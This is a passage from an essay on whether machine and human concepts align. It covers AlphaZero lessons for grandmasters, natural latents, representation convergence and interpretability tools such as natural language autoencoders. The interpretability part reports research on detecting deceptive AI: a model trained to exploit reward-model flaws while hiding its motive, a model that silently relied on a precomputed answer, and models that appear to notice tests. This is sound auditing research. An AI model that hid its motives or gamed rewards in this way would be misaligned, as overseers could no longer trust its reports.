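|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

In an informal trial, Gemma offered "lack" as one synonym for the single-sentence word. This makes little sense to an English speaker, but when the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. So two models can share a use of an English word that people don't share, even though both learned the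 word from human writing. People could easily miss this if they only read the models' explanations, and the researchers found it only by trying the word out.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a harder test because it learned chess without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* still found many human chess concepts in its activations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that human players don't have.

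They first compared AlphaZero's activations for 17,184 positions from its own games with its activations for as many positions from human games. In one late layer, the activations for its own games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. The positions themselves were no more varied (728 directions against 730). This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, though a direction need not be a concept. The researchers then searched for individual concepts:

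1. They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, because these were likely to involve something it had learned late in training.
2. AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead along many possible lines of play. For each position, the researchers took the line it preferred and several that it judged worse. They looked for a direction v in the activations that satisfied v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> at every step t, where z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> is the activation on the preferred line and z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> the activation on a worse one. If a plan worked by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. They favoured directions that used few of the activation's numbers, to keep out irrelevant information.
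3. They tested whether each concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of those positions and took a test on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
4. They tested whether the remaining concepts were new by trying to rebuild each v from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and then from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always did better, which eliminated another 27.1%.

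Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both tests. Schut and colleagues taught some of the concepts that passed to four grandmasters, identified in the 2023 preprint as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

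| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Together | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The published table gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16.)

One concept was to provoke weaknesses in the opponent's position and plan long-term to exploit them. In one of its four puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which tempted the opponent to advance a pawn, and then brought it back to the same square. AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, but the sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before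 the lesson and two afterwards.

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same on three and did worse on two. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, describes a concept that involved giving up material to gain space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but rejected a similar idea in a later puzzle because the opponent could keep an extra pawn.

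The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The researchers report a standard error of 0.12, but their counts seem to imply at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation. The gain would still be more than twice the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to luck alone. But with four people and about a hundred answers, the study cannot show much about how well such teaching works in general, and the researchers call it a proof of concept.

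It is also hard to tell what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may only have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though the researchers think players this strong do so anyway. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, the researchers compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The grandmasters had no such comparison group. A group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped to separate learning a concept from learning to expect surprises. The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

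Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's concepts differ from human ones partly because it plays under different conditions. Human players tire and run short of time, so they often simplify a winning position or set problems that a human opponent may get wrong. AlphaZero trained against itself, with no penalty for winning slowly. Wittgenstein's point about the lion applies here in a modest form, but people still learned at least something from AlphaZero despite the different conditions.

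### Whether existing words are enough

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* concedes that a longer description in old words may always be able to explain a new idea, but argues that we still need new words because long descriptions are awkward to reuse and combine. English speakers can make "houseboat" and "courthouse" from "house", but could not easily make them from a paragraph about buildings where people live. This is a good argument for new words, but it doesn't require alien content in Cappelen and Dever's sense, because a concept that is tedious to describe can still be described.

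The experiments with language models give the doubters some support. In the table of seven concepts, the longer descriptions did nearly as well as the new words, and most of the difference comes from one concept, the frequent use of "like". Without it, the averages are about 92% for the descriptions and 90% for the new words. A person could easily have described even that concept in English. The researchers had described all seven in English to generate the training examples, so this test could not have revealed a concept that English lacks.

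Hewitt and colleagues came closer with a word for responses to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference response. Anyone can understand that definition, but a writer can't work out from it what to write. Using the new word produced such a response 67% of the time, compared with 28% for putting five examples in the prompt. When the researchers asked for responses that were also short and full of numbers, the new words scored 0.48 on a combined measure and the examples 0.39. For short responses alone, the examples worked better, succeeding 92% of the time against 74% for the new word. So new words seem most useful when a concept is easy to define but hard to apply. The researchers didn't include an English description in this comparison, so the results don't show that one would have failed.

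The grandmasters could explain individual moves in ordinary chess terms, but Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common. They suggest that a truly novel concept may need a new term, because any description in existing words will make it resemble something familiar. Some of their directions may also not correspond to a single concept. To test whether existing words are enough for a concept, researchers could give some players the best available written description of it and others the puzzles with AlphaZero's lines. If both groups improved equally on new puzzles, the words would have been enough.

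## Whether different minds form the same concepts

New words and chess lessons would matter less if minds that learn about the same world usually formed the same concepts. Quine gave a reason to doubt that they do, since two models can make exactly the same predictions and still work quite differently inside. But babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from this contrast and ask when one agent can be certain that its concepts will translate into another's.

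### When a translation is guaranteed

Alice and Bob are idealised reasoners who observe the same world. They agree on how to divide their observations into two parts, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, and they assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe. But each explains the observations with their own hidden variable, called a latent, which is Λ<sub>A</sub> for Alice and Λ<sub>B</sub> for Bob.

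Both latents have to satisfy a condition called mediation. Once an agent knows the latent, neither part gives any further information about the other:

P(X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = P(X<sub>1</sub> | Λ) × P(X<sub>2</sub> | Λ)

A latent may also satisfy redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work it out:

Λ = f<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>) = f<sub>2</sub>(X<sub>2</sub>)

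Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both conditions a natural latent. An example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Anyone can measure it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once they know it, they can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the details of a distant one.

By the theorem, if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of whichever latent Bob uses. So anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could in principle work out the value of Alice's.

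To see why, suppose Bob's latent has a particular value. By mediation, the two parts are then independent. Alice's latent can be computed from either part, and the two results always match. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, just as two dice thrown separately always match only if both are loaded to show the same number every time. So fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's.

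The converse of the theorem is also true, so only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use a trivial latent, such as X<sub>1</sub> itself, which satisfies mediation because someone who already knows X<sub>1</sub> can learn nothing more about it from X<sub>2</sub>. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's, she must then be able to compute her latent from X<sub>1</sub> alone. Bob could equally have chosen X<sub>2</sub>, so she must also be able to compute it from X<sub>2</sub> alone. Her latent therefore has to satisfy redundancy.

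### Two thousand coin flips

Suppose Alice and Bob watch 2,000 flips of a roughly fair coin, with the first 1,000 and the last 1,000 as the two parts. Alice's latent is the coin's bias, its long-run share of heads. Given the bias, the two halves are independent, so mediation holds. Either half gives an estimate of the bias with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 0.016, so redundancy holds approximately. Bob may think in terms of betting odds or how the metal is distributed in the coin, but Alice can recover the bias from whatever he uses.

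Now suppose Alice's latent also records how the first flip landed. It still satisfies mediation, but that flip can't be recovered from the second half. Even with all 1,999 other flips, she could only guess it, with about an even chance of being right. If Bob's latent records only the bias, nothing in it corresponds to this part of hers.

How they divide the flips also matters. Redundancy would fail if they treated each of the 2,000 flips as a separate part, because a single flip reveals very little about the bias.

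Few real concepts would satisfy the conditions exactly, but the guarantee weakens gradually. Let ε<sub>red</sub> be the most uncertainty, in bits, that either part alone leaves about Alice's latent, and let ε<sub>med</sub> measure how far Bob's latent is from satisfying mediation. Then

H(Λ<sub>A</sub> | Λ<sub>B</sub>) ≤ ε<sub>med</sub> + 2ε<sub>red</sub>

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin that could have any bias. Alice's latent is whether heads or tails came up more often in a batch of 1,000 flips. Knowing a second batch leaves her with about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that (ε<sub>red</sub>), so knowing the bias leaves her with at most about 0.12 bits. If ε<sub>red</sub> were 0.5, the bound would be one bit, which is the most uncertainty a yes-or-no concept can have, so it would guarantee nothing.

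### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem shows that a translation exists, but finding it may be very hard, because Bob's latent could hold the right information scrambled like an encrypted file. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words stand for which latents.

The theorem also does not settle what Quine's "gavagai" refers to, because a rabbit and a rabbit stage are always present together and would count as the same latent.

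A more serious limit for communicating with machines is that the theorem covers only the parts of the world about which both agents make the same predictions. The factories in "Autofac" never seem to predict what people want, so the theorem doesn't cover the concept "no longer wanted". It also doesn't cover anything a machine predicts better than people do.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether a particular machine's concepts are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that many will be. Any latent that satisfies mediation contains at least the information in the natural latent, so a system with limited capacity would benefit from keeping only that information. A system that must work when some of its inputs are missing would benefit from tracking whatever it can recover from the others. This argument is plausible, but it needs evidence from real machines.

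### The platonic representation hypothesis

Much of that evidence comes from a debate that began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and text are the shadows in this analogy, and the networks supposedly recover the reality behind them.

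The numbers in two networks' activations cannot be compared directly, so Huh and colleagues compared which things each network treats as similar. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, and gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each item i, they found the k = 10 items with the most similar activations in each model and counted how many were on both lists:

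score = average over i of |N<sub>image</sub>(i) ∩ N<sub>text</sub>(i)| / k

If a photograph and its caption share two of their ten nearest neighbours, the pair scores 0.2. A pair that shared all ten would score 1, and unrelated models would score about 0.01.

Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, and so did better vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more alike. But the highest score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

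They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove that it happens in an idealised world. Some networks learn to judge whether two observations a and b occurred close together, and the ideal network of this kind represents their similarity as

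log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

plus a constant. If two events each occur in 10% of moments and occur together in 5%, the ratio is 0.05/0.01, so they coincide five times as often as chance would predict. The ratio is the same whether a network sees pictures of the events or reads descriptions of them, and both networks therefore arrive at the same similarities.

This proof requires each picture and each description to identify the event completely, but real pictures and descriptions don't. Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and whether words can describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse.

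### The dispute over convergence

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that width and depth can each make larger models look more alike when they aren't. Width matters because some similarity measures can give high scores by chance when a model has many numbers per item and researchers test it on few items. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so more layers give more chances for a high score by luck. Two models with 30 layers each require 900 comparisons.

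To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images and repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. If τ is a level that shuffled pairs exceed about 5% of the time, the corrected version of a score s is

max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

A score of 0.5 becomes about 0.17 if τ is 0.4. They applied this adjustment to 204 pairs of vision and language models and checked how closely the scores still followed the language models' ability.

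| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with ability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centered kernel alignment (CKA) | Similarities among all the items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape, after fitting one set of points onto the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are closest to each item | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between items or their overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Huh and colleagues had chosen to measure neighbours partly because they doubted that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, matters. If they are right, the agreement on neighbours is the important result.

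However, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the neighbours agree only roughly. Among 1,024 varied images, the closest match to a car may be any other car. Among millions, a vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. For one such pair of models, the agreement score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. It held steady when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, rather than a fixed number. Pairs of models that both handled images, or both handled text, kept agreeing as the collection grew.

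A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, but models with the same representation would agree at every level of detail. Koepke and colleagues found that neither stronger language models nor richer captions produced fine-grained agreement, and that the gains in agreement from greater ability levelled off in recent models. So the evidence supports shared broad categories much better than a shared model of reality. Broad categories may be enough to tell a machine to avoid cars, but they would help less with a rule against harm.

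*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that, among language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained networks were more alike than trained ones, with CKA similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612 respectively. Untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, so much of their similarity must come from their shared design. The similarity that remained after training was mostly in how the models process their input, and it was strongest on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Two models could therefore represent a question in similar ways and still reason about it differently.

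Researchers have not settled the dispute. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but sees no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the hypothesis may mistake spurious correlations for shared representations. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures Gröger and colleagues compared differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting for the best match over many layers can remove the signs of overall convergence. If so, the absence of those signs after the correction doesn't rule out overall convergence.

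### Translating between machines

If two networks arrange the same things in the same way, someone should be able to translate between them without a dictionary, much as programs have done for human languages. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole passages. Their method, vec2vec, gets a million embeddings from each of two models, computed from different texts. It learns to convert both kinds into a common form and from there into either model's format. Training has four aims:

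- Translated embeddings should be indistinguishable from the other model's real ones.
- An embedding converted to the common form and back should come out unchanged.
- So should one translated into the other model's format and back again.
- Passages should keep their similarities to one another after translation.

Jha and colleagues tested each translation by checking whether it was closer to the other model's embedding of the same passage than to its embeddings of thousands of other passages. They used five text models, which gives 20 directions of translation. In six of these, the two models had the same type of underlying network and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation, so the other 14 are a better test. The table also includes ten directions to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images.

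| Passages | Directions | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training texts | 14 between text models | 82% to 100% |
| Tweets | 14 between text models | 53% to 100% |
| Medical records | 14 between text models | 1% to 60% |
| Similar to the training texts | 10 to or from CLIP | 0% to 72% |

Each translation had 8,192 candidates (800 for the tweets), so guessing would almost never succeed. The results for ordinary text are strong evidence that these models organise it in a similar way. But the training was unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several attempts. Training also needed a lot of data. In one direction, 50,000 embeddings from the source model gave 81% correct matches, while 10,000 gave 1%.

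Jha and colleagues also took embeddings of 50 company emails from a model they treated as unknown, translated them into the format of a known model, and used existing tools to turn them back into text. For some pairs of models, the recovered text revealed information about as many as 80% of the emails. People may therefore be able to interpret an unfamiliar model by translating its embeddings into those of a model they can already read. The researchers claim this only for models with the same training objective and the same kind of data, and the weak results with CLIP suggest their caution is justified.

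### Whether the gap with people will close

Networks could become more like one another without becoming more like people. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, who proposed the new words described earlier, expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as systems become superhuman. Huh and colleagues' argument for convergence is compatible with this. If difficult tasks force machines towards the same concepts, people who can't do those tasks may never need those concepts.

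There is some evidence that machines' concepts converge with people's. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they appear near each other in photographs, and the result roughly matched how people perceive them. Language models trained only on text gave a similar arrangement. This is encouraging, but colour is a simple case, and cameras are designed to record colours in a way that suits human eyes.

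Evidence from AlphaZero supports both sides, since it learned many human chess concepts by itself but also seems to have some that grandmasters lacked. Chess may make shared concepts more likely, because the player and the program see the same board and follow the same rules. The view that the gap between human and machine concepts widens as machines pass human ability seems most plausible where a machine's predictions are much better than people's, which is also where the natural latents theorem offers no guarantee. None of these studies measured that change, so the view remains a forecast.

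Most of the evidence comes from comparing networks trained on human data. People chose what to photograph and wrote the captions, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people. The networks may agree because they have a common background, as did Schelling's respondents who chose Grand Central Station.

Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that are good at many tasks, so it gives little reason to expect convergence in a fusion controller. They accept that a specialised system may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality as a whole. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), convergence among networks that predict the results of actions is largely unexplored. People should probably test whether a machine that learned without human data shares a concept with them before assuming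 that it does.

### Concepts before values

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can try to make them share values. They describe a young child who watches someone pour a drink from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one and believes there is now more of it. An adult and this child could both want to divide juice fairly and still disagree about how. Correcting the child's values would not help, because the child lacks the concept of volume.

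Machines make similar mistakes. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that had learned to use the label "wolf" for the snow in the background of wolf photographs. As long as every wolf is standing in snow, such a classifier agrees with people about which pictures show wolves. But a rule that protects wolves would fail to protect a wolf on grass, even if the machine followed it perfectly.

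The word "before" is too strong for the fusion controller, because its makers can limit its current regardless of what concepts it has. The argument is much more convincing for machines that receive open-ended instructions, since their makers can't list every case in advance. Language models now come much closer to Rane and colleagues' goal of communicating in natural language as people do with one another, but the Google models' odd use of "lack" shows that they haven't fully reached it.

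It is also hard to define when a machine's concept matches a person's. One common standard, called disentanglement, requires each number in a machine's representation to depend on only one feature of the world, such as an object's colour or its shape. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, argue that this is not enough. A number could depend only on temperature but jump about so erratically as the temperature rises that nobody could read the temperature from it. Marconato and colleagues instead ask whether the machine can use its representation to communicate with a particular person. The answer may depend on the person, since a doctor may need an explanation that uses the word "intraepithelial", which the patient may not understand.

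## Reading a machine's internal states in human words

People have no codebook for reading a network's activations, and the tools meant to provide one differ mainly in how much interpreting people still have to do.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one thing in a network's activations. They collect activations h from inputs where they already know the answer, such as chess positions with and without a check, and look for weights w and a threshold b such that w · h > b when the answer is yes. This works whether or not the network has learned any language. But researchers can train probes only for things they think to label, and a probe may respond to something that merely accompanies the labeled thing. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites probes that ranked deceptive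 responses above honest ones at least 96% of the time but also responded to some texts that discussed deception without being deceptive.

Sparse autoencoders don't need labels in advance. Like any autoencoder, they are networks that turn an input into an internal code and then rebuild the input from that code. They learn a large dictionary of directions and must rebuild each activation from only a few of them. A person or a language model then works out what each direction represents by reading the inputs that activate it most. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so the directions need not be readable. A label can also fit the inputs without capturing what the direction does.

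*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) shows that an accurate label for part of a model can mislead readers about how much the model relies on that part. GPT-2 small, an early language model, had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". A sparse autoencoder found fifteen directions that each responded strongly to one particular name. Removing one of them made the model favour that name less, so the directions did represent the names. But the model did the task almost as well with all fifteen removed, and was still right on 98% of the prompts.

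An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activation as part of its input and answers questions about it in sentences. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they know from the text the other model was reading. Denamganaï notes that oracles have also recovered secrets that researchers had trained a model to keep, even though the secrets appeared nowhere in the conversation.

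A question can prompt an oracle to invent a plausible answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle confidently gave an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. Rewording the questions shifted the oracles' scores by about 10%.

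### A round trip through English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, writes text as an oracle does but doesn't need questions with known answers. It works in four steps:

1. Researchers run ordinary text through the model they want to understand and copy the activation at one point in the text, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. A second language model, the verbaliser, receives the activation in the place where the embedding of a word would normally go. A fixed prompt asks it to describe the activation, and it writes four or five short passages.
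3. A third model, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to produce the original activation.
4. Training adjusts both models to make the reconstruction more accurate. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, training minimises the reconstruction loss

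L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the average squared distance between the two. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A system that always answered with the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

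Training the verbaliser and the reconstructor together is in effect a Lewis signalling game, and the loss doesn't favour English over any other code. Both start as copies of the model under study, which can already use English, but the verbaliser has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and at first it writes nonsense. In some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising, so the two models were presumably developing a code of their own.

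The researchers therefore added a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each passage stopped. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

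During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style it learned in the warm start. If p(w) is the probability that it now gives to a next word w, and q(w) the probability that it gave after the warm start, the penalty grows with

Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)]

Andreas and colleagues used this kind of measure to compare the beliefs produced by two messages. The penalty discourages drift into a private code, but it doesn't require what the verbaliser writes to be true.

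The resulting text seems to work mostly as ordinary English. Paraphrasing it, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French reduced the FVE only slightly. In a separate test on an NLA for a small open-weight model, Denamganaï had an outside model reword the text. The median rewording did about 2% as much damage as substituting the description of a different conversation, although one in twenty did more than 25% as much.

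An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained. Nobody knows how much of this is unimportant detail and how much is content that the verbaliser cannot put into English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the second possibility because a model with a hidden trigger for some behaviour may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

### Russian replies and a hidden motive

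The method helped researchers work out why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the NLA's text referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each involving a different language, the text repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

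The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, and they later found such data. The NLA's text didn't prove this explanation, but it helped them find the data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs in an auditing game whose answer they knew. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. Its training text included documents about a made-up Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by reward models, the models that score answers during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these preferences and hide the reason. An AI agent then investigated the target, and it won if it discovered that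 the target knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models.

Anthropic reports that agents who couldn't see any of the target's training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. When agents could search the part of the training data that held the fake documents, they did well without an NLA, and having one didn't help.

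It is also unclear whether the winning information came from the activation or from the verbaliser's own weights, which held traces of the fake study because the verbaliser started as a copy of the misbehaving model. The source would matter little to an auditor looking for a hidden motive, but information from the weights would be weaker evidence of what the target was computing at that moment. However, an NLA that read a later layer didn't mention reward models at all, which suggests that the activation mattered.

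### What a good reconstruction proves

The central objection to NLAs is that a text can be good enough to reconstruct an activation without describing it accurately. Šekrst and Geld imagine an NLA writing that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the activation is the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstruction. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not change the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would affect the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction. Similarly, the reversed translation of the printed digits passed an internal check because the check never compared it with anything outside the system.

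Denamganaï tested how much this matters in practice, using an NLA for the model Qwen2.5-7B. He compared the NLA's description of each conversation with rival descriptions. One rival changed only the word "trademark" to "copyright", which made one claim false. The reconstructor served as the judge, and the winning description was the one that led it closer to the real activation. This judge had an advantage over a human reader, who never sees the activation.

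| Rival description | How often the original beat it |
|---|---|
| The NLA's text about a different conversation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| The same text with one claim made false | 60% |
| The same text with one word swapped mechanically | 48% to 51% |

The NLA's text was therefore excellent for identifying which activation it belonged to, but barely better than chance for ruling out a false claim. The reconstructor's greater sensitivity to wording than to truth helps explain this. Its output was already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Adding one false claim increased that error by only 0.06 degrees on average, while a light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

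The 60% comes from only 35 conversations with one NLA, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73%. The test also assumes that the NLA's original text was true. NLAs make many false claims, and replacing one false claim with another gives the judge no reason to prefer the original, so the real ability to detect falsehoods could be somewhat better than 60%. But all these claims were about the conversation, so anyone could have checked them by reading it. The test doesn't show how well an NLA does with claims about what a model intends.

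Denamganaï cites other studies that support the same conclusion. Sviatoslav Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that his descriptions could be used to retrieve the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. He took this mostly as a sign that the round trip was working, not that the descriptions were good, and simple probes classified the same activations more accurately. Audrey Anurin found that several published NLAs largely summarise the preceding text and rely heavily on made-up quotations. A summary is often enough to tell one conversation from another, so retrieval may succeed without any insight into the model.

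In another of these studies, Zhang and Turner deliberately gave an NLA a warm start full of implausible claims. By the end of training, it reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as an ordinary NLA's 0.70. A language model acting as judge rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary NLA. The ordinary NLA's figure had also fallen during training, from 21% after its warm start. The judge's accuracy is uncertain and the results come from a small model, but they cast doubt on the hope that training for reconstruction leads to true descriptions.

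### Checking the text against the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely accept that a description can be false even if it allows a good reconstruction. They use descriptions as a source of hypotheses, which they test by other means. The best of these tests change something inside the model. In an earlier experiment that Šekrst and Geld use as their standard, researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The replacement would probably not have had that effect if the original feature had meant something else.

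Researchers can run a similar test on NLAs by editing the text and checking whether the reconstructed difference changes the model's behaviour (see the next section). They can also compare the text with an independent analysis. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a rigged calculator that returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An analysis of which internal features had contributed to the output supported this.

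An easier safeguard is to trust themes more than details. Given a passage about the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, an NLA got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about themes were true more often than specific claims. Claims that recurred in the NLA's texts for neighbouring words were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But false claims about a related subject helped the reconstruction more than false claims about an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld argue that this is to be expected if training rewards closeness to the subject rather than truth.

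Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, offer more encouraging evidence. They combined activations arithmetically, for example by adding the ones for "France" and "Rome" and subtracting the one for "Paris", and gave the result to verbalisers that had never trained on such combinations. If the text reflects the activation, it should mention Italy. Across four models, the text named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted one. In cases where the word in the role of "Rome" never produced the expected word by itself, the figure was still 77% to 82%. The text therefore depends systematically on the content of the activation. This supports what a description says about the subject of an activation, but not what it says the model is doing with that subject.

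Those claims matter most when people want to know whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic found signs of this suspicion in the NLA's text for 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The signs became rarer when researchers made several of the test prompts more realistic, and the model itself hardly ever mentioned a test. But Šekrst and Geld point out that an internal state that registers artificial-sounding prompts would show the same pattern without being a belief about being tested. They argue that independent checks are missing in the cases NLAs are meant for, since nobody has a separate record of what a deployed model believes or hides. They suggest marking every untested claim about a state's purpose as a hypothesis. This seems right, and NLAs would still be useful for finding things to investigate.

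### Better NLAs and longer training

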